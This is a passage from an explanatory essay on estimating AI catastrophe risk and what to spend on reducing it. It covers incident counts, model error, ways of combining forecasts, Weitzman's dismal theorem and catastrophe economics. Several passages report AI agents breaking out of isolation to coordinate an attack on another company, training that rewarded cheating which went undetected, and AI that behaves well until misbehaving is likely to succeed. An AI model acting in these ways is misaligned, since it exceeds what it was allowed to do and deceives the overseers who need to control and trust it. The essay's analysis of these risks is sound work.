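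Narayanan and Kapoor dismiss all such comparisons because none provides evidence about whether people will develop AI far more capable than themselves or lose control of it. This is a fair criticism of the numbers. But people who call AI a normal technology are also making a comparison. They don't derive a probability from it, though it probably influences which policies they prefer.

### Learning from smaller harms

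The Automated AI Risk Outlook also forecasts smaller losses caused by AI, starting from a thousand deaths or a billion pounds. In September 2026, Tim Harford, an economist who writes for the Financial Times, suggested that losses of this size, which people can observe, might provide evidence about larger ones. AI forecasters would then be more like astronomers, who learn about huge asteroids from small ones.

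Researchers keep records of smaller harms. The AI Incident Database collects public reports of events in which an AI system caused harm or nearly did. Stanford's *AI Index* for 2025 lists 233 incidents for 2024, and the yearly count has risen sharply since about 2021. One statistical model fitted to the database projects six to eleven times as many incidents a year by 2030, or growth of roughly 43–62% a year for five years. It projects the fastest growth in malicious misuse, misinformation and failures of system safety.

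In tests on data from 2022 to 2024, the model did not always beat a simple average of recent years, but it did much better in 2024, when incidents surged. A model that assumes rapid growth will do well in a year of rapid growth, so its result in 2024 is weak evidence that the growth will continue until 2030.

The model also predicts recorded incidents rather than actual ones. If the database captured 10% of incidents one year and 40% a few years later, the count would quadruple even if the actual number stayed the same. One person compiled about half of the reports, so the count may depend partly on how much time that person has. Reports also arrive late, which makes the latest year look safer than it was. People use AI more every year, too. If use grew tenfold while incidents grew sixfold, each use would have become 40% less likely to cause an incident, although the total harm could still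 have risen.

Even a perfect count of incidents would leave out their severity. In the summer of 2026, developers' own AI agents broke into outside systems. Singal's *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony* describes a case from July in which OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another coordinated an attack on another company. OpenAI found out only when the victim told it. Ordinary people suffered no known harm. A yearly total counts that attack the same as a chatbot spreading a false story, though the attack is much more informative about whether developers can control their systems.

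### When small harms are a guide to large ones

Extrapolation from small harms to large ones works only if both come from the same process. Asteroids meet this condition because they obey the same physics at every size, but AI incidents have many unrelated causes. Fraud with faked voices could increase a hundredfold without making extinction any more likely. Similarly, injuries from handling materials were a poor predictor of deaths in American mines.

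Suppose a database lists 1,000 incidents in a year, including two in which AI agents escaped their developers' control. The next year, fraud declines and the total falls to 500, but the number of escapes rises to ten. Someone worried about losing control of AI should follow the number of escapes, which has increased fivefold, because the total would make AI look half as dangerous as before.

It can be hard to tell whether even those incidents share a cause with a catastrophe. Breakthrough Journal attributes the July attack to the conditions of the test. Training had rewarded cheating that went undetected, and OpenAI had then switched off its usual safeguards and given the agents impossible tasks in a poorly secured environment. On this account, better security would prevent a repeat, and the attack is weak evidence about the products companies sell. A more worried reader could accept all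 this and still expect undetected cheating to be harder to stop in more capable systems. They would disagree about whether the cause will persist, which one incident can't settle.

Unlike asteroids, AI systems could also change how the frequency of small harms relates to the risk of large ones. If some systems behave well until misbehaving is likely to succeed, as Carlsmith feared, small incidents would become rarer as the systems became more dangerous. A fall in incidents should therefore reassure forecasters less than a rise should worry them, unless developers can show why incidents fell.

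Forecasts of smaller harms also have a more modest use, because people can score them within a few years. Narayanan and Kapoor favour forecasts of AI milestones and economic effects for the same reason. A forecaster who repeatedly predicts too few or too many incidents has reason to think the model behind the predictions is biased, even if it remains unclear how far that model applies to extinction.

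### Very low estimates are unreliable too

The lack of relevant cases is also a problem for anyone who claims that the risk is tiny. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg argued in *Probing the Improbable* (2010) that the chance of a mistake in the argument can matter more than the probability the argument gives. This is *model error*, and the full calculation has to include it:

P(catastrophe) = P(argument sound) × P(catastrophe, if sound) + P(argument flawed) × P(catastrophe, if flawed).

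Suppose an argument puts the risk at one in a million. If it has a 1% chance of being flawed, and the risk would be 1% in that case, the total is

0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000101,

or about one in 10,000. That is a hundred times the original estimate, and about 99% of it comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong. The same doubt makes little difference to a high estimate. If the argument had put the risk at 10%, the total would be 9.9%.

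Narayanan and Kapoor quote a similar warning from the philosopher Nick Bostrom and consider it reasonable. They add that no model can calculate the chance that it is wrong, so a forecaster who follows the advice has to guess. Both new numbers in the example are guesses. The risk if the argument fails is usually the more important one, because it can vary much more. If that risk were one in 10,000 instead of 1%, the total would be only two in a million.

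To estimate the chance of catastrophe if the argument is wrong, a forecaster has to set the argument aside and ask what else AI resembles. If the estimate based on the argument is one in a million and the argument has a 1% chance of being wrong, using the 0.1% figure from earlier technologies raises the estimate to 11 in a million. Using the 50% figure from displaced species raises it to one in 200.

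## Turning probabilities into expected cost

A government that accepts one of these probabilities, even if it is uncertain, has to decide how much to spend on lowering it. To decide, it needs an expected cost, first in deaths and then usually in money.

### From a forecast to expected deaths

The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel gave a 2% chance that AI would kill at least 10% of the world's people by 2050. With a population of about 8.3 billion, the expected number of deaths is at least

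0.02 × 0.10 × 8.3 billion = 16.6 million.

Over the 24 and a half years from the survey to the end of 2050, the expected toll averages roughly 0.7 million deaths a year, slightly more than the about 600,000 from malaria. But the malaria deaths occur every year, and the panel's forecast implies a 98% chance that no such catastrophe happens.

The figure is a minimum because it uses a death toll of exactly 10% of people for every global catastrophe. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, experts gave a 12% chance of a global catastrophe caused by AI and a 3% chance of extinction, so about a quarter of the catastrophes they expected would kill everyone. If the same share applies to the panel's forecast, and the other catastrophes kill exactly 10%, the mean death toll is 32.5% of humanity and expected deaths rise to 54 million, or 2.2 million a year.

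The Delphi study's probabilities can't be converted in this way, because its top level of severity covers deaths, financial losses and intangible harms. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that these harms may not be equivalent. A permanent worldwide dictatorship, for example, might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to the one million that meets their threshold.

### Putting a price on the deaths

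Economists usually convert deaths into money with the *value of a statistical life*, which they infer from what people pay to avoid small risks. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to lower their own chance of dying by 1 in 100,000, they would together pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. US agencies use values of about $10 million or more when they assess safety rules, according to *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025).

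At $10 million per death, 16.6 million deaths cost $166 trillion, or $6.8 trillion a year. That American value is too high for the world as a whole, because poorer people can afford to pay less for safety. If the value is proportional to income, and the average income worldwide is about a sixth of the American average, the cost is about $1.1 trillion a year. Many people would object to valuing lives by income, but using the American value everywhere would imply payments that most countries could not make.

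The method also assumes that willingness to pay rises in proportion to the risk. Someone who would pay $100 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 chance of death would then pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% chance, which is more than a year's income for the average American. To avoid certain death, the same person would have to pay $10 million, which hardly anyone has. People's choices about small risks are therefore weak evidence about what they would give up to avoid large ones.

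Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*, convert deaths into lost consumption instead. They value a statistical life at six times a person's lifetime consumption, based on published estimates of three to ten times. They then treat a pandemic that kills 3.5% of people as equivalent to a 17.5% fall in everyone's consumption, five times the share who die. This fivefold multiplier can't apply to much larger catastrophes, because one that killed 20% of people would be equivalent to the loss of all consumption.

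### Combining forecasts that disagree

How a forecaster combines conflicting probabilities can change the expected cost more than the price of a life does. In the adversarial collaboration, the concerned group's median for an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20% and the sceptics' was 0.12%. Giving the two equal weight, the ordinary mean is 10%. The *geometric mean of odds* is much lower. To calculate it, convert each probability p into odds, p/(1 − p), multiply the two, take the square root and convert back:

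√(0.25 × 0.0012) = 0.0173, or a probability of 1.7%.

If the forecaster thinks that one of the groups is right and that each is equally likely to be, the expected cost of a catastrophe with loss L is

0.5 × 0.20 × L + 0.5 × 0.0012 × L = 0.1006 × L.

The expected cost is the ordinary mean of the probabilities times the loss. A forecaster who used 1.7% instead of that mean would be acting as if the concerned group had only an 8% chance of being right.

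One argument for the geometric mean is that the ordinary mean responds very little to changes in low forecasts. If the sceptics found evidence that lowered their estimate from 0.12% to 0.0012%, the ordinary mean would stay at about 10%, while the geometric mean would fall from 1.7% to 0.17%.

The geometric mean also gives the same answer whether forecasters combine their views before or after seeing new evidence. Suppose a test result is twice as likely if AI will cause a catastrophe as if it won't. Doubling each group's odds and then taking the geometric mean gives 3.4%, and so does doubling the odds of the combined 1.7% forecast. With the ordinary mean, updating first gives 16.8% and averaging first gives 18.3%. The answers differ because the groups are still weighted equally after the update. The concerned group considered the test result more likely in advance, so its weight should rise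 from 50% to 54.5% when the result appears. Both orders then give 18.3%.

The geometric mean makes sense when forecasters make noisy estimates from the same evidence, because averaging can cancel some of their errors. The two groups in the collaboration disagreed more deeply, about worldview, so the ordinary mean is the better choice for expected cost. But equal weights need to be justified. If the concerned group has a 10% chance of being right, the weighted mean is only 2.1%.

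### Weitzman's dismal theorem

Even when everyone agrees on the evidence, the expected loss may not be finite. The economist Martin Weitzman derived this result, which he called the dismal theorem, for climate change (Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*). A simplified version has five steps:

1. Let C be future consumption per person after subtracting any damage, with today's level set to 1. An extra unit of consumption is worth more to people who have less. A standard assumption is that its value is C^(−η), where η measures aversion to risk. If η = 2, halving consumption makes an extra unit four times as valuable.
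2. Let Y be the natural logarithm of C. The value of an extra unit is then e^(−ηY). Its average over all possible futures, multiplied by a discount factor, is how much consumption society should give up today to guarantee one extra unit in the future.
3. If Y has a normal distribution with a known mean μ and a known standard deviation s, that average is e^(−ημ + η²s²/2), which is finite.
4. In practice, people have to estimate s from a limited number of observations. Averaging over every value of s that remains possible turns the normal distribution into a Student-t distribution, in which the probability of a very low Y falls only as a power of its size.
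5. As Y falls towards minus infinity, e^(−ηY) rises exponentially, which is faster than any power can fall. The average is therefore infinite, and no sacrifice today is too large.

Suppose η = 2 and the probability density falls with the tenth power of Y. An outcome of Y = −20 is then about 1,000 times less likely than Y = −10, but an extra unit of consumption there is worth 485 million times as much. More data make the tail thinner but don't change the conclusion, because the tail still follows a power law after any finite number of observations.

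At Y = −10, however, consumption is 1/22,000 of today's level, and everyone would be dead long before it fell that far. Weitzman recognises this problem and gets a finite answer by limiting how bad an outcome can be, using something like the value of a statistical life but for civilisation as a whole. His answer depends heavily on that limit, much as the estimated average severity of wars depends on how a forecaster caps the tail.

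Weitzman assumed a 5% chance that doubling greenhouse gases would eventually warm the world by more than 10°C and a 1% chance of more than 20°C. He called these numbers "wildly uncertain" and thought the uncertainty was a reason to take the risk of extreme warming seriously. Weitzman (2011) later wrote that he was far more committed to the basic ideas behind his approach than to the technicalities.

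### How Nordhaus and Pindyck replied

William Nordhaus, who built some of the first economic models of climate change, argues in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010) that the theorem needs unusually strong assumptions. One is that losing all consumption is infinitely bad. Under this assumption, if a $10 trillion programme could deflect a killer asteroid, society would have to pay for it however unlikely the asteroid was, even at odds of one in 10^1,000,000. Societies don't behave this way, and Nordhaus sees no reason they should.

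A heavy tail alone also does not make the expected loss infinite. Suppose the chance that consumption falls below a small level c is proportional to c^α, where α is the tail exponent. The probability density is then proportional to c^(α−1). The loss of utility is proportional to c^(1−η), where η measures aversion to risk. The expected loss is the integral of their product, c^(α−η), which is infinite near zero only if η is at least 1 + α.

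To estimate the exponent, Nordhaus collected falls in output per person in 188 countries from 1950 to 2007. For ten-year falls of at least 15%, the exponent was about 4.2, so η would have to be above 5.2 for the expected loss to be infinite. He concludes that the tail isn't heavy enough for that. But for falls of more than 70%, the exponent was about 2.4, so η would only have to be above 3.4, which is within the usual range of 2 to 5 given by Martin and Pindyck. The most extreme observations all come from Liberia, though, and a country in ruins can still receive outside aid, so these data are weak evidence either way about a worldwide collapse.

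Nordhaus also disputes the climate numbers. Weitzman averaged the 95th percentiles of 22 studies, which is right only if all of them drew on the same data. Combining independent studies should narrow the range. Nordhaus also infers an alarming but finite upper limit of about 12°C on the warming from doubled carbon dioxide, based on 400,000 years of ice-core records.

His last objection is that the theorem doesn't include policy. If no available measure could prevent the very worst outcomes, those outcomes add the same loss to every option, so a government can't use them to choose between options.

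In the same 2011 symposium as Weitzman and Nordhaus, Robert Pindyck argued that it makes little sense for an extra unit of consumption to have unlimited value. If its value has a ceiling, expected loss is finite even with a heavy tail, and outcomes beyond the ceiling count no more than those that just reach it. A thin-tailed distribution can then justify more spending than a heavy-tailed one, because it may give more probability to outcomes that are very bad but less extreme.

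*Testing the dismal theorem* checked the theorem against estimates of the damage done by an extra tonne of carbon dioxide. Results from two of three climate-economy models did not support it. The third model's results supported it at low discount rates, and a collection of previously published estimates gave it qualified support.

The replies to Weitzman are right that the expected loss from AI is finite, since it can't exceed 8.3 billion deaths. But much of his practical point still holds, because a forecaster who leaves out the worst outcomes can miss most of the expected loss. In the example with 54 million expected deaths, extinction accounts for 41.5 million.

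### Why catastrophes can't be assessed one at a time

Martin and Pindyck show that a government should not always prevent every catastrophe whose expected cost exceeds the cost of prevention, because paying to prevent one leaves people with less to spend on preventing the next. Even if preventing AI catastrophe, pandemics and nuclear war would each be worthwhile on its own, preventing all three may not be.

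In the simplest example, two catastrophes will each halve future consumption unless society prevents them. With η = 2, society would give up 40% of its consumption, now and in the future, to prevent either one. To prevent both, it would give up 60% rather than 80%, because each further sacrifice hurts more as people become poorer.

Now suppose that preventing each catastrophe costs 35% of consumption. Considered alone, each is worth preventing. Welfare, on a scale where higher is better, is as follows:

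| Catastrophes prevented | Welfare |
|---|---|
| None | −5.00 |
| One | −4.62 |
| Both | −4.73 |

Society does best by preventing only one catastrophe. Preventing a second would raise its willingness to pay from 40% to 60%. That increase is a third of what remains after the first sacrifice, which is less than the 35% cost.

The general rule needs two quantities for each catastrophe. If w is the share of consumption society would give up to prevent it, and τ is the share that prevention actually costs, then

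B = (1 − w)^(1−η) − 1 and K = (1 − τ)^(1−η) − 1

measure the benefit and the cost in terms of welfare. The best set of catastrophes to prevent is the one with the highest value of

(1 + sum of the Bs) ÷ (product of the (1 + K)s).

Because the benefits of preventing several catastrophes add while the costs multiply, once society has decided to prevent catastrophe 1, preventing catastrophe 2 is worthwhile only if its ratio of benefit to cost, B₂/K₂, exceeds 1 + B₁ instead of 1.

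Starting with the most valuable project and working down the list can also fail. In another of their examples, which has three catastrophes, the best one to prevent on its own isn't part of the best combination, which is the other two. Finding the best combination requires comparing every possible set.

Martin and Pindyck applied the rule to rough estimates for seven catastrophes, each of which seemed worth preventing when considered alone. With η = 2, the best choice was to prevent a pandemic, nuclear terrorism, bioterrorism, floods and storms, but not a climate catastrophe or earthquakes. With η = 4, it was to prevent a climate catastrophe as well, but no longer bioterrorism or storms. A higher η means greater aversion to risk, which strengthens the case for preventing the rare event with the largest losses.

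The threat of one catastrophe can also make preventing another more valuable, because a loss does more harm to people who may already be poorer for another reason. In the simplest example, society would give up 40% of its consumption to prevent one of the two catastrophes when both threaten, but only 33% if the other didn't exist.

The interaction matters only when the total cost is a noticeable share of the economy. It would be important for a programme that cost several per cent of GDP, but it is no reason to reject a $10 billion precaution.

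### How much to spend on AI risk

Jones's estimate for AI is on that scale. In his model, people divide their income between consumption and reducing a one-time risk of extinction, which arrives after about ten years. They care only about their own lives. The best share of income to spend, s, satisfies

s/(1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life.

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending to reduce it rises by 1%. The value of life is measured in years of consumption, and $10 million is about 180 years of the average American's consumption. With a 1% risk and an effectiveness of 0.01, multiplying effectiveness, risk and the value of life gives 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8%, so people should spend nearly 2% of their income on reducing the risk.

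For the full model, Jones has to assume how risk responds to spending:

| Input | Baseline | Range in simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction risk without spending | 1% | 0–2% |
| Share of the risk that spending could ever remove | 50% | 0–100% |
| Share of that removable risk eliminated by spending one year's GDP | 50% | 0–99% |
| Value of a statistical life | $10 million | $5–15 million |
| Years until the risk arrives | 10 | 5–20 |

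Each additional dollar removes less risk than the one before. Under the baseline assumptions, the best spending level is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. If spending could remove only 20% of the risk, the best level would be 5.9% of GDP. If people also cared about one future generation as large as the present one, the best level would be 29.5%.

Jones then drew the inputs at random ten million times from the ranges in the table. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP a year. It was at least 1% in 65% of the draws and zero in 33%. Widening the range of risks to 0–10% raised the average to 20.7%.

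Spending nothing is best when even the first dollar buys too little safety. With Jones's other baseline inputs, this happens when the ten-year risk is below about 0.24%. The model therefore turns the disagreement about forecasts into a disagreement about whether to spend at all. Suppose each forecast of existential catastrophe by 2100 refers to extinction and the risk is constant until then:

| Forecast by 2100 | Risk over ten years | Best spending, share of GDP |
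|---|---|---|
| Concerned group, 20% | 2.9% | 27% |
| Ordinary mean, 10% | 1.4% | 19% |
| Geometric mean of odds, 1.7% | 0.22% | 0% |
| Sceptics, 0.12% | 0.016% | 0% |

Two forecasters with the same information could thus recommend 19% of GDP or nothing, depending only on how they combine the forecasts.

The zeros deserve little weight, though. At the baseline, spending 1% of a year's GDP, or almost $300 billion in the United States, removes only about 0.7% of the removable risk. A few cheap measures that removed more than that could be worthwhile even at the sceptics' probability. But nobody has measured how effective spending would be, so the high figures depend on a guess as well. Jones compares his results with the COVID-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4% of GDP when facing a 0.3% risk of death, but he doesn't claim that this response was the right size. He said in an interview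 with Stanford's business school that he couldn't give the exact number either (Gilson, 2026).

### Whether the danger passes

Jones assumes the risk comes only once. If it keeps returning, preventing it this time saves less, but the difference is small for people alive now. Someone with 30 years left to live who faced another 1% risk every decade would lose less than 2% of those years on average.

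The difference is much greater for anyone who also counts future generations. David Thorstad, one of Carlsmith's reviewers, has argued that the huge value often claimed for reducing extinction risk depends on the risk becoming very low later. Suppose each century that humanity survives has value v, and the chance of extinction is r in every century. The expected value of the future is

v × [(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + …] = v × (1 − r)/r.

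Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f raises the expected value of the future by f × v, where v is the value of one century. Eliminating this century's risk is therefore worth v, whether the risk per century, r, is 1% or 20%. When r is higher, a precaution prevents more risk, but the future it protects is likely to be shorter, and the two effects cancel exactly.

If the risk is 20% in this century and every later one, cutting this century's risk by a tenth adds a tenth of a century to humanity's expected future. If the risk instead falls to 0.1% a century after this one, the same cut adds 20 centuries, 200 times as much. People who expect such a fall often argue that humanity will have solved how to control AI, or that advanced AI will protect it from other dangers. Thorstad's argument doesn't show that they are wrong, but it means that a high estimate of today's risk can't establish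 the value of reducing it without an argument about how the risk will change in later centuries.

The panel's forecasts give little support for a steep fall. The yearly risk they imply of a global catastrophe from AI drops only from 0.09% to 0.06% after 2050, which is still almost 6% a century. However, the forecasts end in 2100, and most of the global catastrophes they cover may fall short of extinction.

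### Tiny probabilities of enormous losses

Nordhaus's asteroid illustrates what philosophers call *fanaticism*, in which a tiny chance of an enormous loss outweighs everything else. If trillions of people could live in the future, a one-in-a-billion reduction in the chance of extinction could count for more than saving thousands of lives today. Many people think this shows a problem with using expected value.

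If forecasters ignore probabilities below some cutoff, the result depends on how they divide up the risk. A 1% risk over a century is about 1 in 3.7 million each day. A government with a cutoff of one in a million would count this risk if it assessed the century as a whole, but ignore it if it assessed each day separately.

Another remedy is to cap how much any outcome can count, as Pindyck did for consumption. This also has a drawback, because past some point even an enormous increase in a benefit can't justify a slightly lower chance of getting it. Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas describe a series of choices that starts with a certain benefit. Each step lowers the chance of success slightly and makes the benefit vastly larger, which seems an improvement. If every step cuts the chance by 1% of its previous value, it is one in a million after 1,375 steps. Anyone who prefers the original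 certainty to that gamble has to reject at least one step, or accept that a series of improvements can make things worse.

A more practical reply is that nobody can estimate such probabilities well enough to act on them. A measure that might reduce the risk of extinction by one in a billion might also increase it by as much through some effect nobody has considered. Without evidence about which is more likely, the expected benefit could be positive or negative.

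This objection is weaker against most published AI forecasts, because the probabilities they give are not tiny. Jones's baseline result assumes a 1% risk and places no value on future generations. The objection is stronger against a particular grant or regulation whose effect on the total risk may be tiny and uncertain.

### Tolerable-risk thresholds

Decision-makers often set a probability cutoff instead of calculating expected value for the most extreme events. Building codes, for instance, may require protection against a 100-year earthquake and disregard anything rarer. Nordhaus proposes checking such rules by repeating the analysis for events with yearly chances of 0.1%, 0.01% and so on. If the safe distance from a fault settles at 100 metres, the cutoff does no harm. If the distance keeps growing, the decision depends on tail events that the cutoff ignores.

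Safety regulators also set limits on the risk itself. Britain's Health and Safety Executive generally treats a yearly chance of death above 1 in 10,000 as intolerable for members of the public living near an industrial hazard, and a chance below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Between these limits, operators must keep reducing the risk until further measures would cost far more than they are worth.

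If a catastrophe kills exactly 10% of people, the panel's 2% forecast gives each person about a 1 in 12,000 chance of dying from it each year, just inside the British limit. If it kills 32.5% on average, the chance is about 1 in 3,800, well outside the limit.

A limit on individual risk doesn't reflect how many people could die together, so the regulator has a separate guideline for large accidents. It considers the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people intolerable if such an accident is likely more than once in 5,000 years at a single site. The panel's forecasts for 2031 to 2050 imply a global catastrophe from AI about once in 1,100 years, which exceeds that limit. The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration gave a 0.12% chance of existential catastrophe by 2100, which implies one about every 64,000 years and would meet the limit for 50 deaths. A regulator could reasonably set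 a far stricter limit for an event that might kill everyone, but it would still have to decide which forecast to compare with that limit.
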